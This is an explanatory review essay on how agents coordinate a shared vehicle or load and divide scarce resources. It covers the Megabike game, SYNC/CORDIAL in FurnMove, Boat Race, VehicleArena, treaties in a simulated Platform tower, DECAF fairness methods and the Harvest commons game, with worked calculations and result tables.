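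Scott and colleagues could borrow the idea of comparing rules in advance, and testing several search radii would have been a simple way to do it. The calculation is harder to apply to a Megabike, because a rider who plans as if the others did nothing is planning to pedal an eight-person vehicle alone. The method also assumes that everybody obeys the rule, and Megabike riders may not.

### Contracts against deliberation

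Scott and colleagues conclude that their results demonstrate "the improved performance of social contracts over social deliberation". The number of meetings supports this if performance means fewer negotiations. They did not test whether social contracts lead to better decisions or longer survival, because they left the direct comparison to future work.

The proposed experiment would compare groups that deliberate without contracts with groups that use contracts without deliberating. The number of riders who left their bike or were forced off it would serve as a sign of how content the riders were. A contract would count as a good substitute for deliberation if it led to at most about 10 percent more departures, for example 55 instead of 50.

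That seems a weak test. Riders can be content with a group that is heading for the wrong lootbox, and a contract that makes expulsion difficult would reduce departures without improving anything else. The experiment would also need a penalty for long discussions, such as making riders lose energy or use extra rounds. The published game loop has no such penalty, so it leaves out the main reason for preferring a contract.

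In the nearest available comparison, *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) put groups of six language-model agents into a gridworld, a public goods game and a trading game. Some groups had no rules. Others started without rules and voted on amendments every ten turns. The rest had to follow a fixed set of rules that a search program had found beforehand by generating and testing many versions. A score combined productivity, survival and the absence of harm, with a practical maximum of about 0.6.

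The fixed rules did best in the gridworld and in the public goods game, where they scored 0.472 against 0.376 for the rules that agents voted on. The difference in trading was not significant. But the public goods rules came from a search on a game that multiplied contributions to the shared pool by 1.5. When Niranjani and colleagues lowered the multiplier to 0.75, every contributed token lost a quarter of its value, yet the fixed rules still required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and punish those who didn't. The fixed rules then did worst, scoring 0.477 against 0.536 for groups that wrote their own rules and could see the new multiplier.

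A central part of the fixed rules was that members could pay to punish one another, but the agents who voted never proposed this. Niranjani and colleagues attribute this to a reluctance to legislate against one's own group. The reluctance was not complete, since their examples of voted rules include a 5 percent penalty for low contributions.

For the Megabike, the useful finding is that a rule that fits its conditions can beat one the members work out for themselves, but can turn harmful when conditions change, much as the fixed search radius did once the nearby lootboxes were gone. This does not test contracts against deliberation in Scott and colleagues' sense, because the voting groups also had standing rules and nobody asked the other groups to agree to theirs. All the agents ran on one language model, and agents running on another might vote differently.

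A contract may also change what agents decide, not only how fast they decide it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), language-model agents sharing a fishery wrote laws as short programs, which ran automatically in every later round if a majority approved. When there was enough fish for all, 75 percent of groups with laws lasted without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 percent of groups without them, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When fish were scarce, laws brought no significant gain because agents drafted laws to remove a member and then voted them down.

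Rehm also varied when one such law would take effect while keeping its text almost the same. The law got 8 percent approval when a preview named the member it would remove immediately, and 55 percent when the removal would happen later. Megabike riders might likewise accept an expulsion rule at the start of an iteration even if they would never vote to expel a particular companion, though whether this is good for the group depends on the rule.

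### Rules that the server enforces

Two of Scott and colleagues' arguments for contracts don't depend on survival. One is transparency. When riders vote, nobody can see how each one reached its decision. Under a contract, everyone, including the researcher running the simulation, can read the thresholds that determine where the bike may go. This is quite useful on a vehicle where riders can hide their effort and a lookout can lie.

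The central server can also enforce the rules by evaluating them itself, so that no rider can misapply one for its own gain, for instance by claiming that a distant lootbox is within the limit. This moves computation from the agents to the server, so a complex agent that needs more time doesn't lose out to a simple one that answers first.

Still, the server in this design evaluates rules but doesn't move the vehicle. It can remove a lootbox from the list, but three riders who dislike the remaining target can still brake. In principle a rule can use any quantity in the simulator, so the server could measure how hard each rider pedals and require a minimum. That would deal with free riding, but only by dropping the assumption that effort is hidden. Outside a simulation, somebody would also have to build the sensors and run the server, and the riders would have to trust whoever did this instead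 of one another.

Strict enforcement also has a drawback. *Self-governing systems* argues that members must sometimes be able to break a rule, because breaking it can show that it needs changing. The article also warns against letting a computer determine the options and leaving people only to choose among them. It is concerned with human agency, which scripted riders don't have, but the practical problem arises on a Megabike too. If the limit is 1,000 units and the server removes a rich lootbox at 1,050 from the list, the riders may never discuss whether the limit is too tight. The server could instead show them the excluded lootboxes and let a two-thirds majority overrule it, though the riders would then occasionally have to vote.

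## Can learning agents learn to steer a vehicle or load together?

A rule can settle where a shared vehicle should go, but the riders still have to coordinate their actions to get it there. They may fail to do so even when they want the same destination, as when two riders see a rock ahead and one steers left while the other steers right. If their interests differ, some may refuse to cooperate, as when a tired rider brakes because the others have chosen a distant lootbox.

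Experimenters can't tell from the vehicle's movement alone whether a group's problem is matching or refusal. They can separate the two by giving all the agents the same reward. No agent then has a reason to refuse, so any remaining failures come from poor matching or poor learning. Most research on learning agents that move one object together does this, so it provides good evidence about matching but almost none about refusal.

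### Ways of combining several inputs

The difficulty depends partly on how the vehicle turns several inputs into one movement. Avraham and Mirsky (2024), in *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries*, call this the operation protocol. Suppose two riders each steer 30 degrees to the right and a third steers 30 degrees to the left:

| Protocol | Result | What one rider can do alone |
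|---|---|---|
| **Required agreement** | No turn | Block every turn |
| **Summed forces** | 30 degrees right | Cancel another rider's effort |
| **Averaging** | 10 degrees right | Pull the vehicle off course |
| **Majority vote** | 30 degrees right | Nothing, unless the others are split |
| **Designated driver** | Whatever the driver chooses | Everything as the driver, otherwise nothing |
| **Override** | Any of the above, unless one rider steps in | Replace or block the result, if entitled to |

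Avraham and Mirsky give an example of a limited override. A human driver chooses whether to change lanes, and the car's software can either allow the change or keep the car in its lane. The software can't start a lane change itself.

Matching actions is hardest when all riders must agree, because one wrong action stops everybody. A designated driver removes the matching problem, but the other riders then can't use the controls to defend their interests.

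### Why independent choices fail to match

Suppose two riders approaching a rock must both go left or both go right. If each independently picks a side with equal probability, they match half the time. Four riders all match one time in eight, since all left and all right each have a probability of 1/16. Eight riders all match one time in 128.

Riders can do better by favouring the same side. If each of two riders goes left with probability 0.9, they match 82 percent of the time, and if both always go left, they always match. What they can't do by choosing independently is go left together half the time and right together the other half. That would require these joint probabilities:

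| | Second rider left | Second rider right |
|---|---|---|
| **First rider left** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **First rider right** | 0 | 1/2 |

If the first rider goes left with probability p and the second with probability q, independent choices give this instead:

| | Second rider left | Second rider right |
|---|---|---|
| **First rider left** | pq | p(1 − q) |
| **First rider right** | (1 − p)q | (1 − p)(1 − q) |

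Here the bottom row is always (1 − p)/p times the top row (if p is 0, the top row is all zeros). Such a matrix has rank one. The first matrix has rank two, because no multiple of (1/2, 0) gives (0, 1/2), so no values of p and q can produce it. Independent riders can rule out mismatches only if both always go left or both always go right.

The riders can solve the problem by flipping a coin that both can see. They go left on heads and right on tails, so neither has to control the other.

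Riders can match their choices without a shared coin flip if they all see the same rock and follow the same rule, such as "pass on the wider side". Choosing independently causes trouble when riders see different things, when they are still learning and try actions at random, or when an opponent could exploit a predictable pattern. *A Cordial Sync* (Jain, Weihs and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the last case, in which two agents play rock-paper-scissors together against an adversary. Choosing independently lowers the best reward they can expect from 0 to −0.657, where the worst possible is −1.

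In one of Avraham and Mirsky's tests, the learner's partner makes a random choice that the learner can't observe but later has to match. Advice during training doesn't help, because the partner makes a new random choice every time.

### Carrying a television across a room

Jain and colleagues built a task called FurnMove, in which two agents carry a television through a simulated living room to a TV stand. Each agent has 13 actions. It can step forward, turn left, turn right or wait; move with the television in any of four directions; shift the television in any of four directions while standing still; or rotate it. For any given orientation of the agents, only 16 of the 13 × 13 = 169 pairs of actions work. With three agents, about 2 percent of the combinations work.

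Under central control, one program sees what every agent sees and picks all the actions. Under independent control, the agents may exchange messages, but each then makes its own random draw. The researchers' alternative, SYNC, gives the agents the equivalent of a shared coin:

1. The agents exchange short messages.
2. From these messages, each agent calculates the same list of probabilities, one for each of m joint strategies.
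3. Each agent draws a strategy from the list using the same stream of random numbers, so they all draw the same one.
4. Each agent draws an action from its own policy for that strategy.

The joint policy is Π = α₁(p₁ ⊗ q₁) + … + αₘ(pₘ ⊗ qₘ), where αⱼ is the probability of strategy j, and pⱼ and qⱼ are the two agents' policies under that strategy. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every probability in one policy by every probability in the other, as in the second matrix above. Each term has rank one, but the sum can have rank up to m. The riders at the rock need only two strategies, "both left" and "both right", each with probability 1/2.

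The second change was to the training. Learning methods often reward agents for acting fairly randomly so that they keep exploring, but in FurnMove most random pairs of actions fail. Jain and colleagues therefore used a coordination loss, CORDIAL, which encourages variety only among pairs that work. Training minimizes this loss, which equals −β times the average of log Π over those pairs, where β is a small positive number.

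At the rock, with β set to 1, the shared coin gives a loss of −log(1/2), or about 0.69. Independent riders minimize their loss by each choosing left half the time. Their loss is then −log(1/4), or about 1.39, and their choices mismatch half the time. The loss therefore pushes independent agents towards a bad policy. In FurnMove, adding the loss raised the success rate of SYNC agents from 48.8 to 58.7 percent but lowered that of independent agents from 32.8 to 9.9 percent.

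The main comparison used the loss for SYNC and central control but not for the independent agents, which did better without it. Agents saw either a camera view from their own position or a simplified map of the room, which made the task a gridworld. The success rates, in percent, were:

| | Two agents, camera view | Two agents, map | Three agents, map |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent, no messages** | 16.4 | 48.4 | – |
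| **Independent, with messages** | 32.8 | 69.4 | 0 |
| **SYNC** | 58.7 | 76.2 | 57.8 |
| **Central control** | 64.8 | 81.8 | 35.2 |

With two agents and a camera view, SYNC closed most of the gap between independent and central control. It beat independent agents by 26 points, about 16 from the shared draw and 10 from the loss. Using two joint strategies raised success from 32.8 to 50.2 percent, and going from four to thirteen added less than 2 points.

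With three agents, the independent ones never delivered the television. Central control also did worse than SYNC, even though the central program could observe everything. This may be because it had to choose among 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations of actions. So putting one driver in charge isn't always the easiest solution to learn, at least when that driver has to operate everyone's controls.

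SYNC's advantage disappeared in an older task where agents walk freely and need to coordinate only when they lift the television. SYNC agents succeeded 42.3 percent of the time and independent agents 44.9 percent, a difference within statistical error. This supports the researchers' explanation that the shared draw helps when agents have to coordinate at every step. Agents riding a Megabike probably have to do this too.

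Later work showed that the result depended heavily on frequent rewards. *GridToPix Training Embodied Agents With Minimal Supervision* (Jain, 2021) reports that success fell from 58 percent to 1 percent when agents with a camera view received a reward only at the end of an episode. It proposes training agents in a gridworld first and then having the agents with cameras imitate them. The Allen Institute for AI (2022) announced a public competition on FurnMove the following year.

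### Pushing a box without messages

In *Efficient Training in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ge and Ji, 2024), fifteen agents push a box past obstacles to a goal. They know where the goal and any nearby obstacles are, but they can't sense one another. They use shared random numbers and exchange no messages.

The agents' pushes on the box add up, so opposing pushes cancel out. Fifteen equally strong pushes in random directions typically move the box about as far as four in the same direction, because √15 is about 3.9. Agents that explore at random therefore spend much of their early training barely moving the box.

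Ge and Ji gave all the agents a table of 4,000 entries. At each step, the agents all received the same new random number and looked up its entry, which gave a probability for each of six places where they could push the box. In each entry, two opposite sides of the box had clearly different probabilities, so the agents tended to push the same way. Their direction could change with the next number.

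The researchers first tested this without any learning. They counted a step as successful if the box moved at least a third of the greatest possible distance. With random exploration, 21.5 percent of steps succeeded, compared with 89.9 percent with the shared table. The shared table also moved the box more evenly in all directions, scoring 0.911 compared with 0.714 for random exploration on a scale where higher means more even.

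Those figures measure only how well the agents explore. The benefit in training was smaller. Success rates were nearly the same at first, but by the end the agents with the table reached the goal somewhat more often and by shorter routes, especially when each push was only a third as strong as normal. Ge and Ji expect agents that explore randomly to catch up given enough training. They also warn that their table would do badly where the box needs small, careful movements, because it is designed to move the box as far as possible.

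All fifteen agents have the same goal for the box, and the agents in FurnMove have the same goal for their television, so neither study involves a conflict of interest between agents.

### Rowing with an untrustworthy partner

In Boat Race, each player has its own reward and must decide whether to rely on a partner. The game comes from a thought experiment about rowing by the philosopher David Hume. Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) built an early version in *Statistical discrimination in learning agents*, and Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) included another in *Melting Pot 2.0*, a large collection of multi-agent worlds.

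In the 2022 version, six players cross a river eight times to reach apples on the far bank. Nobody can row alone, so players have 75 steps before each race to line up with a partner. The race lasts 225 steps. Once seated, a player can't leave the boat until it arrives. Anyone who fails to cross in time is out for the rest of the episode.

At each step, a seated player can use one of two strokes:

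- Paddling moves the boat one cell every three steps, but only if both partners paddle.
- Flailing gives the boat a 10 percent chance of moving one cell, whatever the partner does.

If one partner flails within three steps of the other's paddle stroke, the one who paddled loses 0.5 points. On a river 15 cells wide (an invented figure), two paddlers would cross in 45 steps and have 180 steps left to eat apples. With flailing, the crossing would take 150 steps on average, and the boat would occasionally not arrive in time.

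The choice between paddling and flailing resembles a Stag Hunt. Paddling brings the best result if the partner also paddles and the worst if the partner flails, while flailing is slow but safe. In the Stag Hunt that Agapiou and colleagues use elsewhere in the collection, cooperating earns 4 if the partner cooperates and 0 otherwise, and the safe option always earns 2. A player should therefore cooperate if it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate.

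Players in Boat Race have little reason for greed, though they do have reason for fear. A player who flails while its partner paddles slows their boat and gets fewer apples, so it gains nothing by exploiting its partner. When the partner flails, sitting idle is slightly worse than flailing too, because the boat can't move whenever the partner misses a stroke. Rowing also uses no energy, so the main temptation on a Megabike is missing.

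Players can still compete for partners. In one test, a trained agent meets five unfamiliar players, four who flail and one who paddles. If the agent tries a new partner in each race until it finds the paddler, the search ends in the third race on average, and the agent can sit beside the paddler in an average of six of the eight races. If the agent watches all the boats during the first race, it can recognize the paddler's steady strokes and sit beside that player in an average of 7.2 races. Both figures assume that nobody else takes the seat.

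Agapiou and colleagues trained several kinds of learning agents for a billion steps each. They published the Boat Race scores as charts, without a table of values. They list the worlds where agents scored close to random play, and Boat Race isn't among them. They describe scores in most of the unlisted worlds as above random but with significant room for improvement. This suggests agents learned something useful about rowing with strangers, though it doesn't show how often they paddled.

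### A passenger who can't drive

*VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shared car in a 3D city, with one agent as the passenger and another as the designated driver. Both are language-model agents, not learning agents. The passenger can ask for a route, a speed or music, and can change or withdraw its requests, but it can't operate the car. The driver controls the speed, brakes, lane changes and turns, and decides how to carry out the requests. A third language model judges whether the driver carried them out.

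The benchmark has 80 tasks in which a language model drives one car and 32 in which language models drive four cars, each with its own passenger and destination. A trip counts as completed only if the car arrives before a deadline without a collision. The researchers set the deadline by timing a standard traffic program driving in the same scene and usually adding 10 seconds.

They tested nine models. These four show how loosely pleasing the passenger and completing the trip were related. Arrivals are in percent, and request scores are out of 100:

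| | Arrivals, one car | Request score, one car | Arrivals, four cars | Request score, four cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.8-Max** | 65.0 | 86.7 | 65.6 | 88.2 |
| **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** | 62.5 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 82.1 |
| **MiMo-V2.6-Pro** | 40.0 | 90.0 | 62.5 | 88.0 |
| **GPT-5.6-Sol** | 20.0 | 80.8 | 9.4 | 78.1 |

GPT-5.6-Sol had no collisions, but it drove at an average of only 11.4 km/h, and most of its trips ran out of time.

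To see how much the passengers mattered, Yang and colleagues removed them for two other models. Arrivals across all tasks rose from 48.2 to 59.8 percent for Kimi-K3 and from 50.0 to 63.4 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash. In 9 of the 21 trips that Kimi-K3 completed only without a passenger, and 10 of the 26 for GLM-5.3-Flash, the attempt with a passenger had failed after the passenger asked to go slowly, the driver obeyed and time ran out.

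The deadline leaves little room to drive slowly for a cautious passenger. If the traffic program takes 60 seconds to cover 600 metres at 36 km/h, the driving agent gets 70 seconds. At 30 km/h, the trip takes 72 seconds and counts as a failure, so the driver can't always satisfy the passenger and arrive on time. But the passenger loses nothing by arriving late, so its requests don't show how a rider would weigh comfort against reaching the destination. Some of the improvement may also come from a lighter workload. In about a fifth of the tasks, the driver acted on a request but missed something else it had to do in the cabin.

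The conflict of interest is clearer between cars, whose drivers make separate trips on the same road. In the matched multi-car runs, a smaller share of surrounding vehicles arrived with every model than with the traffic program. This doesn't show that the drivers gained at other people's expense, because a slow or hesitant car can hold up others and also miss its own deadline.

None of these experiments has agents with different destinations steering a single vehicle together, as a Megabike does. FurnMove could test this with only a small change, the addition of a second TV stand. Each agent could earn 3 points for delivering the television to its own stand, 1 point for delivering it to the other's, and nothing if it never arrived. Neither agent can move the television alone, so both would get nothing if each held out for its own stand. SYNC could help them take turns, but only if the agent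 that lost the draw accepted the result.

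## How can agents divide scarce food when some have first access?

Agents who have steered a vehicle to a container of food still have to divide the food, and some may reach it before the others. Scott, Dubied and Pitt (2022) studied this problem in *Social Motives and Social Contracts in Cooperative Survival Games* by simulating the situation in the 2019 film *The Platform*. Their world is a tower rather than a grid, with one agent on each floor. Every day a platform of food descends from the top, stopping at each floor. Agents can eat as much as they like while the platform is on their floor, but they can't save any. From time to time the simulator moves all the agents to random floors.

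The same problem would arise on a Megabike if the riders nearest the lootbox took from it first. The tower has no pedalling or steering, so the effect of a sharing rule is easier to see.

### How food becomes health

When an agent eats, its health rises by w × (1 − e^(−food/τ)), where w is the gap between full health and a threshold called the weak level, and τ controls how quickly extra food stops helping. If τ is 10, ten units of food yield 63 percent of the maximum gain, w, and twenty yield 86 percent. The same food therefore produces more total health when agents share it evenly. Two agents who eat ten units each gain 126 percent of w between them, whereas one agent who eats all twenty gains 86 percent.

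An agent below the weak level is in critical health. Two units of food are enough to raise it to the weak level, and eating more doesn't raise it any further. If it stays critical for too many days, it dies.

Health also falls every day, and healthier agents lose more, so an agent needs much more food to stay healthy than to stay alive. The daily loss is b + s × (health − weak level), where b and s are constants. If b is 5 and s is 0.2 (invented values), an agent 50 points above the weak level loses 15 points a day, and one 10 points above it loses 7.

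If each of 100 agents eats 2 units every five days, they need 40 units a day in total. The platform in the experiments carries 100 units, so an agent that is willing to eat should starve only if those above it take far more than they need to survive.

### Four motives and three treaties

The agents are scripted, and each has a motive on a scale from 0 to 10. From the low end to the high end, the motives are:

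- **Altruist:** never eats.
- **Collectivist:** eats only to avoid dying. Once its health is critical, it waits a randomly chosen number of days and then takes what it needs.
- **Selfish:** eats enough to stay healthy.
- **Narcissist:** eats as much as it can.

In some experiments, hunger and low floors push agents towards narcissism. The program calculates a hunger score, 1 − health ÷ maximum health, and a floor score, e^(λ × floor ÷ lowest floor) ÷ e^λ. Floor 1 is at the top, "lowest floor" means the lowest the agent has visited so far, and λ is a constant. Both scores are close to 1 for a starving agent at the bottom. The program combines the weighted scores into a target on the motive scale, and the agent moves part of the way there, moving less if it is more stubborn. An agent at 3 with a target of 8 moves to 7 if its stubbornness is 0.2, but only to 4 if its stubbornness is 0.8. Another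 setting limits the total change.

Scott and colleagues programmed their agents to drift towards narcissism in an economy of scarcity, so their conclusion that agents naturally do this can't count as a finding. They suggest that future work try the opposite rule, under which hard times make agents more altruistic.

Agents can also sign treaties with their neighbours and pass them on to other floors. A treaty has a condition, a limit on food and a duration. An agent signs if it trusts the proposer, the treaty doesn't conflict with one it has already signed, and it expects to benefit. Altruists and narcissists never sign. The experiments use three treaties:

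1. Take nothing while your health is above 60 percent of the maximum.
2. Take nothing while your health is at or above the weak level.
3. Take at most 2 units while your health is below the weak level.

Each treaty lasts 60 days. An agent that signs one remains bound by it even if hunger later turns the agent into a narcissist.

### Who survives in the tower

Each simulation has 100 agents, 100 units of food on the platform and a length of 60 days, with a reshuffle of floors every 30 days. New agents replace those that die. Scott and colleagues averaged the results over 30 repeats and ran four sets of experiments:

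| | Starting motives | Can motives change? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | One motive for the whole tower | No | Only the collectivists almost all survive |
| **B** | Mixed | No | Towers with more collectivists do better |
| **C** | 10% altruist, 40% collectivist, 40% selfish, 10% narcissist | Yes | Treaties 1 and 2 do harm, and adding treaty 3 helps |
| **D** | All collectivist, according to the text | Yes, but slowly | Many deaths under treaties 1 and 2, few once treaty 3 is added |

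Pure altruists are scripted never to eat, so the platform reaches the bottom floor still full and they all starve at the same time. The altruists who replace them starve too. Narcissists die in large numbers about every ten days because those on the upper floors leave nothing for the rest. Selfish agents do somewhat better.

Collectivists survive because they eat little and at different times. If all 100 became critical together and waited the same number of days, they would want 200 units on one day and the bottom half would get nothing. Random waiting times spread out the demand. In Scott and colleagues' charts, the scale for collectivist deaths ends at 15, while the scales for the other three motives run to 600.

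Deaths measure these results better than the researchers' other measure, "global utility", which counts food available on the platform as well as food eaten. When an agent has at least as much food as it needs, its utility is 0.2 × need + 0.1 × (food − need), which simplifies to 0.1 × (food + need). Because need rises with each day in critical health, an altruist beside a full platform scores higher as it gets closer to starving, and the altruists' global utility stays positive even though they all die.

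In set B, treaties made little difference because agents signed only those that required what they would have done anyway. In set C, treaties 1 and 2 together led to worse outcomes than no communication. They stopped agents from eating until their health was critical, and by then hunger had made many of them more narcissistic. Neither treaty applied below the weak level, so these agents ate as much as they could, although anything beyond 2 units did nothing for their health. Ten such agents taking 10 units each would empty the platform, using food that could have brought 50 agents back to the weak level.

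Treaty 3 sets a limit at that point. Suppose every agent has signed all three treaties and is at the critical level. On the first day, the top 50 agents take 2 units each and climb to the weak level. If they are still there when the platform returns, treaty 2 forbids them to eat, so the food reaches the other 50. Because the two groups alternate, 100 units a day are just enough for 100 agents. The stricter treaty works by making all agents eat roughly as a collectivist would, whatever their motives.

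The results of set D support the same conclusion, but Scott and colleagues describe its starting population inconsistently. They call the agents collectivists in the text but list 100 percent altruists in the table of settings. The text is probably right, because they attribute the good result to agents signing treaties while they were collectivists, and altruists don't sign. Without treaty 3, the population swung between mostly collectivist and mostly selfish as new agents replaced the dead. With it, the mix of motives was stable, and the scale on the chart of deaths runs to 60 instead of 600.

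### Does the tower support Rawls?

Scott and colleagues argue that agents in the tower repeatedly face Rawls's question of which rules people would choose without knowing their own position. Because the agents agree on treaties that keep a society stable, the researchers see "some psychological and sociological plausibility" in his theory.

The agents do know their current floor, though, and take it into account when considering a treaty. An agent gives its prospects on that floor a weight equal to the days it expects to stay there divided by the treaty's duration. The remaining weight goes to its experience across all floors. With a 60-day treaty, the current floor gets half the weight if the next reshuffle is 30 days away and a tenth if it is 6 days away. The veil therefore has more effect as a reshuffle approaches. It has no effect on starving agents, because an agent in critical health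 considers only the short term.

It also plays little part in these experiments. A 60-day simulation with a 30-day reshuffle period reshuffles the agents only once, halfway through, and many starve before then. The experiments included no tower without reshuffles, so they can't show that uncertainty about future floors made the agents more willing to sign.

A more serious problem is that agents always obey the treaties they have signed. An agent on the top floor has a full platform in front of it, and the agents below see only what it leaves. The hardest question is whether that agent would stop at 2 units, and the program assumes it would. The experiments show that a good treaty saves lives if everyone who signs it complies, but not that agents with first access would comply.

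Agreement also doesn't show that a treaty is good. The agents signed treaties from a list the researchers had written, including two that together left them worse off than having no treaty. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether the stable contract is the best one.

### Equal totals can hide starvation

*In Trust We Survive* (2026) describes a smaller tower for learning agents. It has four floors and four units of food, and each agent needs one unit to survive. The agents move to random floors after every round. They receive rewards for eating and a penalty for starving, but no reward for cooperating.

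If the top agent always takes all 4 units, and we ignore that starving agents die, each agent gets an average of 1 unit per round, because it is at the top in a quarter of the rounds. Each agent would get the same average if everyone always took 1 unit. A fairness measure based on long-run totals would therefore not distinguish the two cases, even though three of the four agents starve in every round of the first.

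### Training agents for fair allocation

*DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) trains agents to balance fairness against total reward. It measures fairness as the negative of the variance in the agents' accumulated rewards. For four agents with 96 points in total, the variance is 0 if each has 24 and 1,728 if one has them all.

At each step, the system works like this:

1. Each agent estimates the long-term value of each action open to it.
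2. A central program collects the estimates.
3. The program picks the combination of actions with the highest total value that doesn't give two agents the same resource.

The estimates weight reward by 1 − β and fairness by β. An agent's fairness reward is positive when it moves closer to the group's average and negative when it moves away. Suppose four agents have totals of 10, 2, 2 and 2. An agent with 2 would get a fairness reward of about 0.61 for earning a point, while the agent with 10 would get about −2.39. Agents therefore learn to value a resource less when they are already ahead.

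Kumar and Yeoh tried three ways of training. Joint training produces one estimate of the weighted combination of reward and fairness. Split training produces a separate estimate of each, so a user can change the weight β without retraining. The fairness-only method adds a fairness estimate to an existing estimate of reward.

One of their test worlds, Job, is a grid of 7 by 7 cells with a job in the centre. Four agents start in the corners, and an agent earns 1 point for each step it spends on the central cell. Only one agent can be there at a time, and an episode lasts 100 steps. Each agent needs six moves to reach the centre, so one that goes straight there and stays earns about 95 points while the others get nothing.

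Kumar and Yeoh compared their methods with two earlier ones. In FEN, each agent learns when to act greedily and when to act fairly. SOTO trains agents to maximise a measure of the group's welfare, either the sum of the logarithms of their totals or a Gini-type score that gives more weight to poorer agents. With β at 0.2 for the DECAF methods, the averages in Job were:

| | Total reward | Worst-off agent | Variance |
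|---|---|---|---|
| **DECAF, joint** | 88.43 | 16.99 | 25.14 |
| **DECAF, split** | 88.63 | 18.13 | 13.38 |
| **DECAF, fairness-only** | 61.68 | 13.13 | 4.59 |
| **FEN** | 94.88 | 0 | 1,683.49 |
| **SOTO, Gini-type** | 80.57 | 4.90 | 242.30 |
| **SOTO, logarithms** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under FEN, one agent in effect kept the job. Split training earned about 6 points (7 percent) less total reward than FEN, but raised the worst-off agent's reward from nothing to 18 points. The fairness-only agents had more equal totals, but their worst-off agent earned less than the worst-off agent under split training.

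The last row shows the weakness of variance as a measure, because agents who all earn nothing are perfectly equal. Kumar and Yeoh chose β by maximising 0.1 × total reward − 0.9 × variance. Under that formula, the agents who never worked score 0, higher than the score of about −3.2 for split training. In their own training runs, they gave agents small random starting totals so that doing nothing wouldn't look ideal.

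The comparison with FEN and SOTO needs some caution, because both were designed for agents that act independently, and Kumar and Yeoh had to adapt them to limited resources. An agent on the job also has to leave if the central program assigns it a move elsewhere, so DECAF, like the tower, doesn't test whether an agent with first access would choose to give way.

### The price of taking turns

Sharing fairly reduces the total reward more when agents change places more often. In a version of Job without the grid, an agent can take the job only if it was free at the start of the step, so every handover wastes one step. If each agent keeps the job for L steps, the agents earn a reward in L ÷ (L + 1) of the steps. Swapping after every rewarded step yields 50 points in 100 steps, while turns of 24 steps yield 96, or 24 points each. DECAF's three methods all came close to the result for 24-step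 turns, with totals of about 96 and at least 21.8 points for the worst-off agent.

Long turns keep the total high, but they work only if agents can survive the wait. With turns of 24 steps, an agent goes 76 steps between turns. If it would starve after more than ten steps without a reward, turns could last at most two steps, and the total would drop to about 67. Fairness therefore lowers the total more when agents can starve than when they only want equal totals at the end.

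An allocator can also encourage turn-taking without further training. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) adjusts the agents' existing estimates of reward, lowering a well-off agent's claim to a resource if giving it to another agent would do more for fairness. The method found solutions in which each agent scored close to 24 points. Without the adjustment, the agent holding the job would never leave under the two welfare measures tested, because both count any agent's gain as an improvement.

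### How far back should fairness look?

Judging fairness by accumulated totals requires deciding how much past gains should count. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, multiply each agent's previous total by a number between 0 and 1 before adding its latest gain. With a factor of 0 only the latest gain counts, with 1 all gains count equally, and with 0.99 a gain loses half its weight after about 69 steps.

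In one test, ten agents shared two resources per step, and two of the agents always had a high need. An allocator with no memory kept favouring those two. One with full memory learned to share fairly in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than the one without memory. The researchers attribute this to the agents' totals, which keep growing in a long episode and give the allocator ever more situations to handle. When past gains were discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, a total could never exceed 100 times the largest single gain, and the allocator learned to share fairly even in the longest episodes.

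Forgetting past gains also changes how an allocator treats a newcomer. If Alice collects resources alone for ten steps before Bob arrives, an allocator with full memory that favours the worst-off gives everything to Bob until he catches up. Kumar and Yeoh point out that this may be unfair to Alice, who took nothing from him. With discounting, her early gains count for less as time passes. Megabike riders who admit someone to an empty seat would also have to decide how much to count earlier gains, since the new rider received nothing from their previous lootboxes but did none of the pedalling to reach them.

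## When do learning agents preserve a shared resource?

In the tower, a full platform arrives every day, however much the agents ate the day before. The supply of apples, fish or groundwater instead depends on how much the users leave behind. Agents that learn by trial and error can preserve such a resource even if each pursues only its own reward. In the best-known experiments, though, they did so by driving one another away, or because the experimenters had changed their rewards.

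### Apples that can run out

In Gathering, the apple-picking game of Leibo and colleagues, an apple returns a fixed number of steps after someone picks it, so players can fight over the apples but can't use them up. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards more often fired the beam that removes rivals, which gives some reason to doubt that far-sighted agents will look after a resource. The gain from removing a rival comes only later, so a short-sighted agent has less reason to learn to aim. When apples came back faster than one agent could pick them, even far-sighted agents left their rivals alone.

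Later in 2017, Perolat and colleagues built a world in which the apples can run out. They called it the Commons Game, and later versions go by the name Harvest. At each step, the chance that an apple grows back on an empty spot depends on how many apples are within two cells of it. Perolat and colleagues used these probabilities:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
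| 0 | 0 | No regrowth |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

The waits apply only while the number of nearby apples stays the same. If agents pick three of the five apples around an empty spot, the average wait for a new apple there rises from 10 steps to 100. An agent does best by picking where apples are dense and leaving sparse patches alone, but in a crowd, other agents are likely to take whatever it leaves.

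Agents can also fire a beam that removes anyone in its path for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit earns no direct reward, and aiming takes a little time.

### Measuring more than the number of apples

Perolat and colleagues describe a group's behaviour with four measures. In these formulas, N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps in an episode, and Rᵢ is agent i's total reward:

- **Efficiency** is the group's reward per step, (R₁ + … + R_N) ÷ T.
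- **Equality** is 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| ÷ (2N × ΣᵢRᵢ), which is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
- **Sustainability** is the average step at which agents collect their rewards.
- **Peacefulness** is the average number of agents in play, meaning those whom no beam has removed.

Equality is 1 if four agents each collect 24 apples and 0.25 if one of them collects all 96. The lowest possible score for N agents is 1/N, so comparing equality scores across groups of different sizes requires some care.

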